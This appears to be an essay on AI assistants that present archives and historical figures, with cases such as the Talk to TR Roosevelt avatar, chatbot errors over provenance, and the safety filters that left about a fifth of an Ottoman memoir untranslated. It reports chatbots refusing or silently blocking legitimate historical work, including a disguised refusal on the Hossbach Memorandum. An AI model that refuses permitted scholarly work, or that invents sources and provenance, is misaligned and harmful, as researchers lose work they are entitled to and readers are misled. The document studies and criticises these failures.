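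Historians made this complaint about the Founders Museum, an exhibition near the White House with more than 40 AI-generated videos of figures from the American Revolution. NPR's *'Founders Museum' from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* (2025) reports that the museum's John Adams says "Facts do not care about your feelings", a slogan of the present-day commentator Ben Shapiro. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association objected that viewers can't always tell a figure's recorded words from the scriptwriter's. The videos were made by PragerU, a conservative media organisation. Marissa Streit, who runs it, called them careful interpretations based on letters, speeches and other writings of the period.

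The scripts can also make people milder than they were. The historian Karin Wulf told NPR that the video of the writer Mercy Otis Warren replaces her sharp criticism of the founders with bland remarks about patriotism and liberty. 404 Media's *I Visited the Freedom Truck to Meet PragerU's AI Slop Founders* found that the travelling version focuses on the poet Phillis Wheatley's celebration of America rather than on how slave traders brought her there from West Africa as a child. People wrote these scripts, so they don't show what a language model would do, but visitors would find it just as hard to notice what any other talking portrait left out.

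An earlier PragerU cartoon raises the opposite problem by having Christopher Columbus tell two children that being taken as a slave is better than being killed. Streit defended the line by saying it would be historically inaccurate for Columbus to condemn slavery, and added that PragerU makes clear that slavery is evil. She is probably right about Columbus, but accuracy doesn't explain why children should hear his opinion from him, in a friendly conversation where the people he enslaved can't reply.

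Specialists can't be relied on to tell real period prose from imitation either. Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave two English scholars 20 paragraphs, half from TimeCapsule and half from the nineteenth century. 45% of their judgements on the genuine paragraphs were wrong. One scholar rejected a passage by Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like the 1990s. Two readers are too few to generalise from, but the result gives no reason to expect museum visitors to do better.

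The other objection is that a period has no single voice, and a model asked for one will tend to produce the voice of the people who left the most documents. Parliamentary and legal texts make up 37% of TimeCapsule's documents. India appears in them more often than Ireland, Scotland or Italy, but mostly as a place to govern, trade with or convert. Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that working-class and colonised people are underrepresented. A "Victorian view" of India from this model would therefore largely be the view of the people who governed India.

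One question in *Chronologic*, about how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, shows how much the choice of speaker matters. An official report of 1882 gave Macaulay's advocacy the decisive role. In 1922 the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu credited Indians themselves, and pointed out that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. When Underwood and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-5.4 the wrong speaker and date for each question, its score on the writing tasks fell from 68 to 54. Models can thus use a precise description of the speaker, and a library that wants a period voice should at least supply one, such as "answer as a planters' editor in 1893" rather than "answer as people did in 1893".

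### Talk to TR

Talk to TR, at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in Medora, North Dakota, is an ambitious attempt to answer questions from an archive in a historical figure's voice. Visitors press a button and question a life-size Roosevelt on an LED wall, who replies in the first person. The exhibit is the last, optional layer of the Living Library, a framework the library developed with Microsoft. The layers beneath it digitise the records, use language models to transcribe and describe them, and let people search them. These layers cover roughly 300,000 records from more than forty repositories and also support Campfire, a text chat that cites documents and doesn't adopt a persona.

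The library added Roosevelt because a search box suits researchers, who arrive with a question and know the archive's vocabulary. Someone who would never search an archive may still talk to a person standing in front of them. This is a better argument for voicing than the argument from historical understanding, because it holds even if the character isn't the most accurate way to present the documents.

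A standing prompt sets the figure's voice, values and diction. It lists modern words and topics to avoid, requires factual honesty, and has separate versions for adults and children. It also contains instructions for sensitive or contested history, but the library's paper doesn't quote them, so readers can't tell whether the assistant, speaking as Roosevelt, is supposed to admit a prejudice, soften it or change the subject.

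When visitors ask about something more recent than Roosevelt's death in 1919, the system looks for a parallel from his lifetime. The library calls this Cross-Era Analogical Grounding. One model chooses a theme and a story from a catalogue of 108, writes a search query, and explains why the story fits the question. The system uses the query to retrieve letters and book extracts. Another model then writes the reply in Roosevelt's voice.

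In the library's example, a visitor asks Roosevelt what he thinks about social media. The system picks the theme of reaching people directly and retrieves passages about the "bully pulpit", his term for the presidency as a platform. It then answers as Roosevelt, saying that newspapers were his bully pulpit and let him bypass party bosses and speak to the people.

Documents can show that Roosevelt used the press in this way, but not that he would have thought of social media as similar, and the opinion depends on that comparison. In 1906 he also gave a famous speech against "muckrakers", journalists who in his view looked only for filth. If the system had drawn its parallel from that speech, it might have had Roosevelt condemn social media, with equally good documents as evidence.

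The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library recognises much of this. It grants in its paper that even a well-grounded reply is something Roosevelt never said, and on its website it tells other institutions to worry less about the technology than about "putting words in a real person's mouth". Visitors see notices that AI generates the replies. The publicity is less careful. LemonSlice (2026), which supplies the moving image, promises that visitors will hear Roosevelt answer "in his own words", and Microsoft's *New AI-powered library lets people meet Theodore Roosevelt* offers a chat with a "lifelike version" of him.

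Nearly 5,000 visitors used the exhibit in its first two weeks, in July 2026. The library measured an average wait of 2.8 seconds before the Roosevelt avatar started speaking, but it didn't measure how faithful his answers were or how often they were anachronistic. It left both to future work because they require checking the answers systematically against the sources. In North Dakota News Cooperative's *Roosevelt AI avatar ready for your questions*, a Microsoft director says that about 50 historians have access to the replies and try to confirm them. That should catch some mistakes, but the library's paper gives no error rate.

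The automatic checks might not stop him from saying something demeaning. A model reviews his replies as he speaks, but by default it doesn't intervene, because the designers decided that no safety check should silence him. They had reason to be wary, since an early filter had ended conversations over harmless phrases such as "killer view".

The library also names archival bias as a remaining concern, since a collection built around one man's correspondence favours him and the people he wrote to. This bias can be hard to notice. Novak (2026), in *President Trump Chats With AI Teddy Roosevelt About the Panama Canal*, quotes the figure calling the canal "one of my proudest battles". Colombians, whose country lost Panama in 1903 after Roosevelt's government backed its secession, might describe the canal differently, but no Colombian figure appears alongside him to give that view.

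### Roosevelt on Native Americans

Orledge (2026) reports in *Theodore Roosevelt’s racist rhetoric complicates his legacy in North Dakota* that the library's leaders want to confront Roosevelt's beliefs about race and Native Americans "head on". In an 1886 speech in New York, Roosevelt cited the saying that the only good Indians are dead ones and said he believed it was true of nine in ten. The library's senior historian, Michael Patrick Cullinane, says the museum has a video about Roosevelt's views of Native Americans and the extermination of Native peoples.

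It isn't clear whether the talking Roosevelt is equally frank, because neither the library's paper nor the North Dakota News Cooperative's coverage includes an answer from him about Native Americans. The News Cooperative quotes him on his nickname, the best presidents and the landscape, and reports that he declines to discuss living presidents.

In Prairie Public's *Presidential library won't shy away from ugly history* (2026), he says the "lonely prairie" made him the man the country came to know. At the library's opening ceremony, his great-great-grandson Theodore Roosevelt V called the same land the homeland of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation, and said the president had promoted land deals that exploited Indigenous people. "Lonely" may well describe how a grieving young man from New York felt there, but it also makes the prairie sound empty.

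Suppose a visitor asked the figure what he thought of Native Americans. Repeating the 1886 remark would be faithful to the speech, but a Mandan child might then hear it from a life-size president in a public museum. If the figure instead said that today's questions belong to the living, the child would be spared, but the answer would hide what the library has promised to confront.

The Roosevelt figure could also apologise. Robbie Lauf, the library's executive director, told an audience that Roosevelt became deeply critical of his own past actions and thoughts. Mark Fox, chairman of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation, told Orledge that he accepts the family's word that Roosevelt's views changed. If Roosevelt wrote down his regret about these particular remarks, the figure could draw on that document. Without one, the software would be inventing an apology on his behalf, and visitors might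 leave with a better opinion of him than the record supports. Loren White, a citizen of the same nation, points out that a later change in Roosevelt's views doesn't alter what his policies did.

An AI speaking as Roosevelt can't explain that a remark was racist, that well-off ranchers around him shared the view, and that Native people still live with the results, unless it stops talking like him. The video can explain all of this because its narrator doesn't have to be Roosevelt. Campfire could too, by quoting the speech, giving its date and place, and adding what the tribes say about it if the collection includes their accounts. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *How we use artificial intelligence* describes the library's AI agent as "a point of access—not an authority". A text chat with citations can fit that description fairly easily, but a simulated president talking about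 his own life is bound to sound like an authority on it.

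## Flagging the source's perspective

An assistant that doesn't play a character, as the simulated Roosevelt does, can make clear whose view it is reporting. There are several ways to do this, and readers learn very different things from them. Suppose the library's assistant has answered the question about Clayton with "About forty workers left the estate because agitators told them to." Its designers could have it use any of these flags:

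| Flag | How it would look at Clayton |
|---|---|
| Attribution in the sentence | "The planters' weekly reported that about forty workers left the estate because agitators told them to." |
| Note on provenance | "Planters owned the weekly and wrote it for other employers of indentured labour." |
| Note on who is missing | "The search found no account of the strike by the workers." |
| Content warning | "The original report contains racist language." |
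| General disclaimer, on every page | "AI wrote this answer and may have made mistakes. Historical records may contain offensive views." |

The great-granddaughter can see from the attribution whose explanation she is reading, and can disagree with it. If she has never heard of the weekly, she also needs the note on provenance to see why its explanation might be self-serving. She learns from the note on who is missing that she hasn't heard the workers' side, and might look for it elsewhere. The assistant knows what its search returned but not what else survives, so "the search found no account" is safer than "no account exists".

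After reading the content warning, she expects language like "an idle race" but has no reason to doubt the story about agitators. The disclaimer would be the same if the answer had come from the magistrate's file, so she can't use it to judge this answer. It also takes the least work of the flags because staff write it once, whereas they can only write a note on provenance if somebody recorded who owned the paper. An assistant gets no credit for any of these flags in the usual faithfulness score.

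### Attribution on Wikipedia

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should name in the text who holds an opinion rather than state it in the encyclopedia's voice. They should state uncontested facts plainly, because "according to" can make a settled matter look doubtful. An assistant that followed both rules could report a steamer's arrival without attribution and still write that the planters' weekly called the workers idle.

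Uncontested facts are harder to identify in an archive than on Wikipedia, where an editor can compare several sources before deciding that nobody disputes a fact. With only one report on Clayton, nothing contradicts "some forty", so the assistant would state the wrong number as fact. A better test might be whether the writer had a reason to distort the fact. A planters' editor gained nothing by misdating a steamer, but might well have wanted a strike to look small.

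Wikipedia's style manual treats "said" and "wrote" as neutral, but cautions against verbs that imply a judgement, such as "noted" and "claimed". An assistant that copied its sources' word choices might write that magistrates "noted" things and labourers "claimed" them, and a filter for offensive words wouldn't catch the difference. Library staff could check for it by counting how often the assistant's answers use each verb for each kind of speaker.

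### Marks on citations and warnings on catalogues

A flag can also go in the citation. American judges still cite decisions from disputes over enslaved people as precedent on contracts, property or evidence. Justin Simard, a law professor at Michigan State University, founded the Citing Slavery Project, which documents the practice. In 2021, the Bluebook, a standard American guide to legal citation, added a rule for citing these cases in response to the project's concerns. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bluebook Revises Rule for Citing Cases Involving Enslaved Persons* (2021) notes that such a change between editions is rare.

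Writers now add "(enslaved party)" if an enslaved person was a party to the case, and "(enslaved person at issue)" if the dispute was about an enslaved person who wasn't a party. CM Law Library Blog's *Bluebook Rule 10.7.1 & The Citing Slavery Project* gives *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which an enslaved man sued for his freedom, as an example of the first, and *Wall v. Wall*, an 1855 Mississippi case, as an example of the second.

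CM Law Library Blog's *The Citing Slavery Project* (2021) quotes a 2020 law review article by Simard. He wrote that judges mostly cite cases that grew out of slavery without acknowledging that origin. He also wrote that they don't consider whether the origin makes a case less persuasive, or whether citing it harms people's dignity.

An archive has similar reasons to flag the planters' weekly, whose origin makes it a weak authority on why labourers went on strike. The concern for dignity applies even to accurate sources. A ship's list may count its "coolies" correctly, but a descendant could still expect the library to acknowledge what kind of list it is.

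Under the Bluebook rule, writers only have to find out who was involved, not decide whether slavery distorted a judge's reasoning. A library could similarly have staff write one tag for each title, such as "(planters' newspaper)", and have software add it to every citation. However, the rule has a large gap because it covers academic writing but not the courts, whose citations carry legal force.

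Archives have often used much broader flags. By September 2021, the US National Archives had put a banner on its online catalogue warning of potentially harmful content. Snopes' *Did National Archives Put ‘Harmful Language’ Alert on US Constitution?* reports that some social media users asked why the country's founding documents might be harmful. The National Archives explained that the banner appeared at the top of every page and wasn't connected to any particular record. Readers can easily mistake a general notice for a comment on the document below it, as those users did.

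Other institutions are more specific about what staff will do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Potentially Harmful Content Statement*, adapted from the National Archives' version, says the House may update its descriptions, a form of correction, but will not alter the records. The Historic New Orleans Collection's *THNOC Statement on Harmful or Offensive Content* (2025) promises extra context where offensive language occurs, so that nobody mistakes its presence for approval. Harvard's *Challenging Content* suggests putting a note in the finding aid, the guide to a collection's contents, particularly where a researcher wouldn't expect disturbing material. It also notes that deciding what counts as challenging can be subjective.

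A reader who uses a chat window may never see any of these notes. If staff put a warning in the finding aid and the assistant retrieves a short chunk of one letter, the warning will reach the reader only if the software stores it with the chunk. The National Archives warns in a separate disclaimer for its AI Search Tool that results may be incomplete or inaccurate and don't reflect the agency's opinion. This is a fair warning about the software, but it doesn't help readers work out whose view a particular record gives.

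### What a chat window hides

Finn and Khosrowi argue that archival assistants obscure how much has happened to a record before anyone reads it. The assistant then selects a few documents and interprets them, but the reader gets a short, fluent text with references. The European Parliament encouraged people to think of Archibot as a way "to chat directly with the Archive's documents". One enthusiast on LinkedIn welcomed this history as "not filtered, not opinionated".

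Finn and Khosrowi consider the objection that people misunderstood archives long before chatbots existed. They reply that people could fairly safely overlook the work of interpretation when experts did it, but that assistants make more errors than experts and are harder to question. This comparison is fair for someone who would otherwise have asked an archivist. But many of Archibot's users would probably have asked nobody, and even a filtered answer may be an improvement for them, as long as they know it is filtered.

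Finn and Khosrowi therefore want institutions to tell users at the outset how many documents an answer draws on, and from what part of the holdings. They also want users to know that a model's safety mechanisms may censor some sources, and that its modern outlook may introduce anachronisms. Another suggestion is to call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an "answer". At Clayton the heading might then be "Synthesis of one document", which sounds absurd but would show readers how little the assistant had to go on. The number matters because readers would soon stop noticing a heading that never changed.

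Finn and Khosrowi are unsure how well disclaimers work. The small print on Luxembourg's chat describes it as experimental and possibly inaccurate, and Archibot's users can show or hide a summary of how it works. But readers often lack the independent knowledge to recognise a mistake, and a warning that mistakes happen doesn't help them find one. Finn and Khosrowi still recommend clearer disclaimers, which makes sense if these include facts readers can act on, such as the number of documents.

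### A link to a neo-Nazi edition

In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, describes what can happen when a chatbot gets provenance wrong. She asked ChatGPT exactly when in 1938 *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book, was published, because she wanted to place it among that year's events, including Germany's annexation of Austria and the November pogrom.

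ChatGPT first told Waddington that the book's author was Julius Streicher, who was actually its publisher. It then directed her to a real mention of the book in Goebbels's diary, but in a later session it said Goebbels had never mentioned it. In a third session, it gave her a link to what it called a scholarly resource. The linked file was a neo-Nazi edition whose preface honoured Streicher as a martyr.

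The user needed to know who had issued this edition of *Der Giftpilz* and why. A content warning would hardly have helped, since every edition is antisemitic. ChatGPT called this one scholarly, and that false provenance was worse than none. ChatGPT is a general chatbot that can link to anything on the web, while an archive chooses what it holds. But libraries also hold hostile reprints, and an assistant may not be able to tell a reprint from the original if the catalogue entry gives only the original author and date.

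Other chatbots also misidentified sources for her. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a book by the British military writer Liddell Hart and invented a plausible context for it. Another system described antisemitic caricatures on a German election poster as idealised "Aryans", which reverses the poster's message. An archival assistant should therefore take its attributions from the catalogue rather than generate them, and staff should check its account of a source's viewpoint as carefully as they check the dates it gives.

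Waddington also found that models may not mention who is missing from an answer until somebody asks. In June 2025, four models answered a question about effective forest management without referring to Indigenous practices. When she asked why, they produced an apology and the missing material, but didn't explain the omission until she pressed further. A newer model left out the same practices in March 2026. Another platform returned a message that it lacked the capacity to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting about Hitler's war plans that students have used for decades. Waddington considers this a disguised refusal. The notice about safety mechanisms that Finn and Khosrowi propose might at least have suggested the real reason.

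One historian's sessions can't show how often any of this happens, but they support the doubt about disclaimers. Waddington recognised the neo-Nazi edition because she knew the subject, and she points out that people who know the subject need the tool least.

### What content warnings do

Psychologists have tested content warnings on people about to see distressing material. Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention website, summarizes the 2022 version under the same title and gives the results as values of d, the difference between the averages with and without a warning, measured in standard deviations.

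| Outcome | d | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding it | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people more anxious beforehand but made almost no difference afterwards. If the scores follow a bell curve, the d of 0.43 beforehand means that about two-thirds of people without a warning were calmer than the average person with one. With the d of 0.02 afterwards, the share is barely more than half. The result on understanding is based on only three studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

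Warnings probably don't keep many people from reading. In *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (2021), Kimble, Flack and colleagues offered 355 students a passage describing physical and sexual assault and a milder alternative. More than 96% read the distressing passage.

These results may not apply to archives' statements about harmful language. National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings* explains that the meta-analysis excluded general warnings, such as film ratings, and that most of its studies lasted a single session. It also describes a purpose of warnings that this research doesn't measure. For some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, seeing the name or image of someone who has died can violate a cultural prohibition. A warning lets them choose whether to look, which is valuable even if it doesn't make anyone less upset.

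### The claims without a flag

An archival flag should also affect what readers believe. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), using headlines styled as Facebook posts. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, while the other saw "disputed" labels on six of the 12 false headlines.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. When the researchers asked some of the people who had seen labels what a missing label meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

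In a second experiment, researchers used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The stamp reduced willingness to share false headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but willingness to share false headlines without a stamp rose to 36.2%, even though the researchers had told participants that unstamped headlines might not have been checked.

Sharing of false headlines still fell overall, to about 21%, because 12 of the 16 false headlines had a stamp. If both effects stayed the same size however many headlines had stamps, stamping less than about a third of the false ones would do more harm than good.

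An assistant could produce the same effect in a single answer: "The planters' weekly described the workers as idle. About forty of them left at the bidding of agitators." Both sentences come from the same report, but the assistant attributes only the first, so the second looks as if the library had checked it. In the second experiment, adding a "TRUE" stamp to verified headlines removed the effect, because participants could see that the rest were unchecked. A library can rarely verify a claim from 1893, but its assistant could say when another record confirms the claim and when the claim has only one source.

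Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people judge news posts illustrated with AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, but also more hesitant about true ones. It also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. A tag such as "planters' newspaper" might similarly lead readers to doubt the newspaper's sailing dates, though neither research team tested historical records.

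### Who opens the citations

If designers leave the source's perspective to the citations, readers may have to open the planters' weekly to see what kind of paper it was, and few people open citations. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked one of its main cited sources in only about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

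In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and found that even they rarely checked the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. The students mostly gave satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. A family historian may be more careful than someone looking up a shop's opening hours, who has little reason to check a source.

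The layout of sources can affect how much people explore them. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with help from a chatbot. They hovered over its sources about 33 times on average when these were in a sidebar, and about 26 times when they were in a footer. Both groups explored the sources far more than people whose sources appeared only on hovering or in a collapsible list, but every group cited roughly 5.5 sources per essay.

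A library should therefore show sources beside the answer, but it should assume that many readers will see only the answer. If they need to know that planters owned the newspaper, the assistant should say so in the answer.

### Patronising or ignored

Some readers will find flags patronising. The great-granddaughter doesn't need a library to tell her that "coolie" is an insult. One student in *Medical students' views on the value of trigger warnings in education* complained that warnings interrupt a class and make people wonder whether they should be upset instead of thinking about the case. But other readers want warnings. The German students surveyed in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) were fairly positive about them, although their beliefs about the effects didn't match the evidence well.

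The complaint is fairer when an assistant uses a flag to tell readers how to feel than when it uses one to inform them. The great-granddaughter learns nothing from "This language is unacceptable today," but she may not know that planters owned the newspaper. Harvard's advice about unexpected material also applies here. A reader who asks how planters insulted their workers doesn't need a warning about insults, but one who asks for sugar prices might.

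Readers may also stop noticing a flag that appears everywhere. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they thought they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. If archival flags work the same way, attributing every sentence to the planters' weekly could make each attribution less effective. But attributing only some sentences could make the unattributed ones more believable, as in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments.

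An assistant can describe its source once, at the start of the answer: "The only report of the strike that the search found is in the planters' weekly. According to that report, about forty workers left at the bidding of agitators. It does not quote any of them." No claim then looks as if the library has verified it. An answer that draws on several sources would have to name each one as it came up. Even with a single source, someone who copied only the middle sentence into a family history would lose the name of the newspaper.

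## Correcting the source

A flag shows readers whose claim they are reading but doesn't tell them whether it is true. If the library's assistant could read the magistrate's file, the great-granddaughter would probably want it to tell her that the newspaper was wrong. Correction covers four different acts. An assistant might contradict a false fact ("212 workers left, not forty"), replace a term ("labourers" for "coolies"), add a moral judgement ("the editor's remark was racist") or leave something out, such as the remark. Evidence that justifies one of these may not justify another. The magistrate's list, for example, proves the number wrong but doesn't settle whether the assistant should repeat the insult.

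### Contradicting a fact

The number of strikers is an easy case, because a list of 212 people is better evidence than an editor's "some forty". The assistant should still give both figures and their sources, since magistrates make mistakes too and the editor's low figure is worth knowing.

Contradicting a source is riskier when the assistant's outside knowledge is one side of a dispute. Archaeologists disagree about whether Erlitou, a Bronze Age site in China, belonged to the late Xia dynasty or to the early Shang culture that followed. *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that simply assigned the site to the Xia. If an archive held an old excavation report that called Erlitou early Shang, an assistant built on that model might "correct" the report, and readers would mistake one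 side of the debate for a later discovery. In this case, the assistant can only report that archaeologists disagree.

### Words inside and outside quotation marks

An assistant trying to be kind might replace the slur "coolies" in the Clayton report and quote it as "Some forty indentured labourers, an idle race when unwatched, quitted Clayton on Tuesday." Readers expect quotation marks to contain the editor's exact words, so this misquotes him and removes evidence of his prejudice, making him look more respectful than he was. A historian counting how often planters' papers used "coolies" would get the wrong total, and a reader who searched the newspaper for the altered phrase would find nothing.

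The assistant can write in its own sentence that "about forty indentured labourers left the estate" without misquoting the newspaper. Readers won't mistake the phrase for the editor's, and they can still look up his wording. The assistant can also mention once that the newspaper called the labourers "coolies". A library that doesn't want to display a slur even in quotation can use dashes or square brackets, which at least show that someone has altered the text.

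Choosing a replacement for an outdated term can be difficult. Osman Agha of Timișoara, an Ottoman subject, spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria and finished his memoirs in 1724. Tekgürler (2025) points out in *LLMs for Translation* that some of his terms, such as "infidel", are not appropriate for people today. An assistant summarising him needs another word, but "Christians" emphasises religion and "Austrians" emphasises nationality. Osman could make this distinction himself, since in one passage he calls the officers *Nemçe*, or Austrian. Using one modern word throughout would hide when he thought of his captors as a country's army and when as unbelievers. The assistant would also be cleaning up the language of the weaker party, since Osman was their prisoner.

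### Transcriptions that modernise

A model can replace old wording before any reader asks a question. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko had 11 models transcribe 1,030 pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.4% of characters wrong, compared with 22% to 46% for three existing OCR systems on a sample of the pages.

Many of the models' mistakes were modernisations. The models turned дѣло ("affair") into дело, a spelling that Russia adopted only in 1918. They kept the old letter ї in 2% to 30% of the places where it appeared, usually replacing it with the newer і. In books from the 1750s to the 1770s, ї appeared about eight times per document. On a page of 1,000 characters, a model could get all eight wrong and still be 99.2% accurate, so the usual error rate is a poor guide to this problem.

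Some models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also made the text look older than it was by inserting letters that Peter the Great had abolished decades before these books were printed. Describing the period in the prompt helped the models keep the right letters, but it didn't significantly reduce the number of archaic ones. Levchenko concludes that the models treat old Russian as a single style rather than a series of periods.

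Changing a letter rarely changes a word's meaning, but spelling can be political. Russian émigrés kept the pre-1918 letters as a sign of opposition to the Bolsheviks, and the novelist Ivan Bunin swore he would never accept the new spelling. If a model modernised the spelling in an émigré newspaper, readers would no longer see that sign. Current models may well transcribe better than those Levchenko tested. A library can check this by comparing a few transcribed pages with the scans letter by letter.

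### Revising the catalogue

Archivists have more freedom to change their own descriptions, because a catalogue entry is the institution's statement, not the record-maker's. In reparative description, they revise entries that demean, misdescribe or omit people. They might retitle "Coolie disturbances, 1893" as "Strike over unpaid wages at Clayton, 1893", or add a woman's own name where an earlier cataloguer wrote only "Mrs" and her husband's name. But if the magistrate himself wrote "Coolie disturbances" on the folder, the title is part of the record, so archivists would normally keep it, mark it as the original title and put their own description beside it.

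It is good practice to keep a cataloguer's discarded wording too, in a revision note or an old copy of the finding aid. *Describing Archives*, the American standard, tells archivists to document what they do to records and make that documentation discoverable. Older books cite the old title, so someone following a footnote needs it, and a historian of the library may want to know what its staff called people in 1960.

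If an archival assistant's software attaches both the old and new titles to every chunk, the model may use the old title as if it were current. If it attaches only the new title, a search in the old words may miss the file. Staff could store the old title in a separate field labelled "former title, replaced in 2024". The search software could then still use it, and the label would give the model some indication that the library has dropped it.

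### Acton, Creighton and Butterfield

Historians have long argued about whether a history should include a sentence like "the editor's remark was racist." *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* contains an 1887 dispute over how to judge the popes. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, had written a history of the papacy that Lord Acton, a Catholic, thought far too gentle. Acton wanted historians to apply one moral code to people of every rank and, at least within Christendom, every century. He thought any presumption historians made about powerful people should be of guilt, since the law had seldom held them to account. His remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely comes from these letters.

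Creighton replied that doing wrong for an institution was still wrong, but not quite the same as doing wrong for oneself. He said England had once hanged people for stealing sheep because the public thought the crime so serious. Men who sincerely believed heresy was a crime might likewise have made an intellectual mistake rather than a moral one, and he did not feel entitled to condemn them.

Part of Acton's complaint was about facts. He objected that Creighton had called the later medieval papacy tolerant and enlightened, as if there had been no torture chamber and no stake. This amazed him more than a historian defending the Inquisition's severity would have. An assistant could satisfy that part of the complaint by describing what the popes' tribunals did, without condemning anyone.

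Acton also set Creighton the hard case of Charles Borromeo, a papal minister whom the Church later made a saint. Borromeo had written to an Italian government that the pope was impatient to hear that someone had killed certain fugitives, presumably Protestants, for the bounty on them. The question was whether a historian should call him an infamous assassin. When asked who Borromeo was, an assistant could describe both the letter and his canonisation, and attribute the verdict to Acton. Leaving out the letter would flatter Borromeo, and calling him an assassin would adopt Acton's verdict.

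Acton's severity set him apart from the other noted historians of his generation, according to an essay in VQR, an American literary magazine. Butterfield (1931) attacked this severity in *The Whig Interpretation of History*. He thought historians were equipped to be detectives, not judges, and that explaining an act neither condemns nor excuses it. They could show that Mary Tudor persecuted people and work out why, but declaring that she was wrong to do so would only cut the inquiry short.

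Butterfield's advice suits most questions answered from an archive. A reader learns more from hearing why the Clayton newspaper's subscribers liked to think of labourers as idle than from hearing that the remark was racist. But Butterfield was too confident that he could separate description from judgement. He allowed historians to call someone a "fanatic" as an ordinary generalisation about character, yet Colonel Casement used that word for the rebels at Barasat.

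His advice also fails a reader who asks for a judgement, such as whether the manager was wrong to withhold the wages. Replying that values change would be evasive. The assistant could report whether the colony's own labour law allowed him to withhold them, and what the magistrate and the workers thought of it.

### The argument over James Sweet's column

In a more recent dispute over presentism, James Sweet, then president of the American Historical Association, complained in the association's magazine, *Perspectives on History* (2022), that historians increasingly read the past through "contemporary social justice issues" and ignored the values people held at the time. He described a tour of Elmina Castle, a former slave-trading depot in Ghana. The guide had adapted the tour for African Americans, although less than 1% of the Africans who passed through Elmina reached North America, and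 didn't mention warfare or African slavery. Sweet thought such erasures were uncomfortably similar to conservative attempts to remove slavery from American schools. Two days later he apologised for the harm his column had caused and for alienating Black colleagues.

Priya Satia, a historian at Stanford, objected in *Perspectives on History* (2022) that Sweet hadn't identified any scholars who had done what he described. She also argued that the past had its own critics. Indian rebels in 1857 spelled out their fury at British racism, so historians who write about that racism aren't importing a modern concern. In her view, people who listen only to the powerful see the past as more foreign than it was. Malcolm Foley, who studies lynching, argued in a companion reply that historians always choose questions based on what they think is important. He distinguished this from using history to justify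 a political agenda.

Sweet cited the historian Lynn Hunt's 2002 warning against presentism, but Clio and the Contemporary's *What AHA President James Sweet Got Wrong—And Right* (2022) points out that Hunt saw no ready solution to presentism. Historians write for present-day readers about subjects those readers care about. Bunk, a history website, quotes David Bell's middle position that good scholarship balances the strangeness of the past against its connections to the present. Joan Scott replied that Bell and Sweet were both using the charge of presentism to avoid confronting politics.

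Satia's argument suggests that an assistant could answer a prejudice with objections from the same period instead of a present-day judgment. If the collection included a petition in which the labourers objected to being called idle, the assistant could put it beside the editor's remark. Sweet's worry would still apply, because an assistant that searched for people who sound modern could make them seem more typical than they were. It should therefore report who objected and how many objectors it found.

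### The sentences Gemini wouldn't translate

Omissions are harder to challenge than judgements because readers may never notice them. Tekgürler asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate Osman Agha's memoirs into English, one sentence at a time. After two attempts, Google's safety filters had left 174 of the 755 Ottoman sentences (23%) untranslated. The same test on a German version left 19% untranslated, which suggests that the filters were reacting to the content rather than to an unfamiliar language. Tekgürler's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%.

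The filters screen for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content. They blocked a sentence in which Osman accuses someone of sexually assaulting a young woman, and another in which Austrian officers shoot their own troops for murdering Muslims. One sentence that set off all four filters describes a beating and a blacksmith's *kerhâne*, which meant a workplace in Ottoman Turkish but means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

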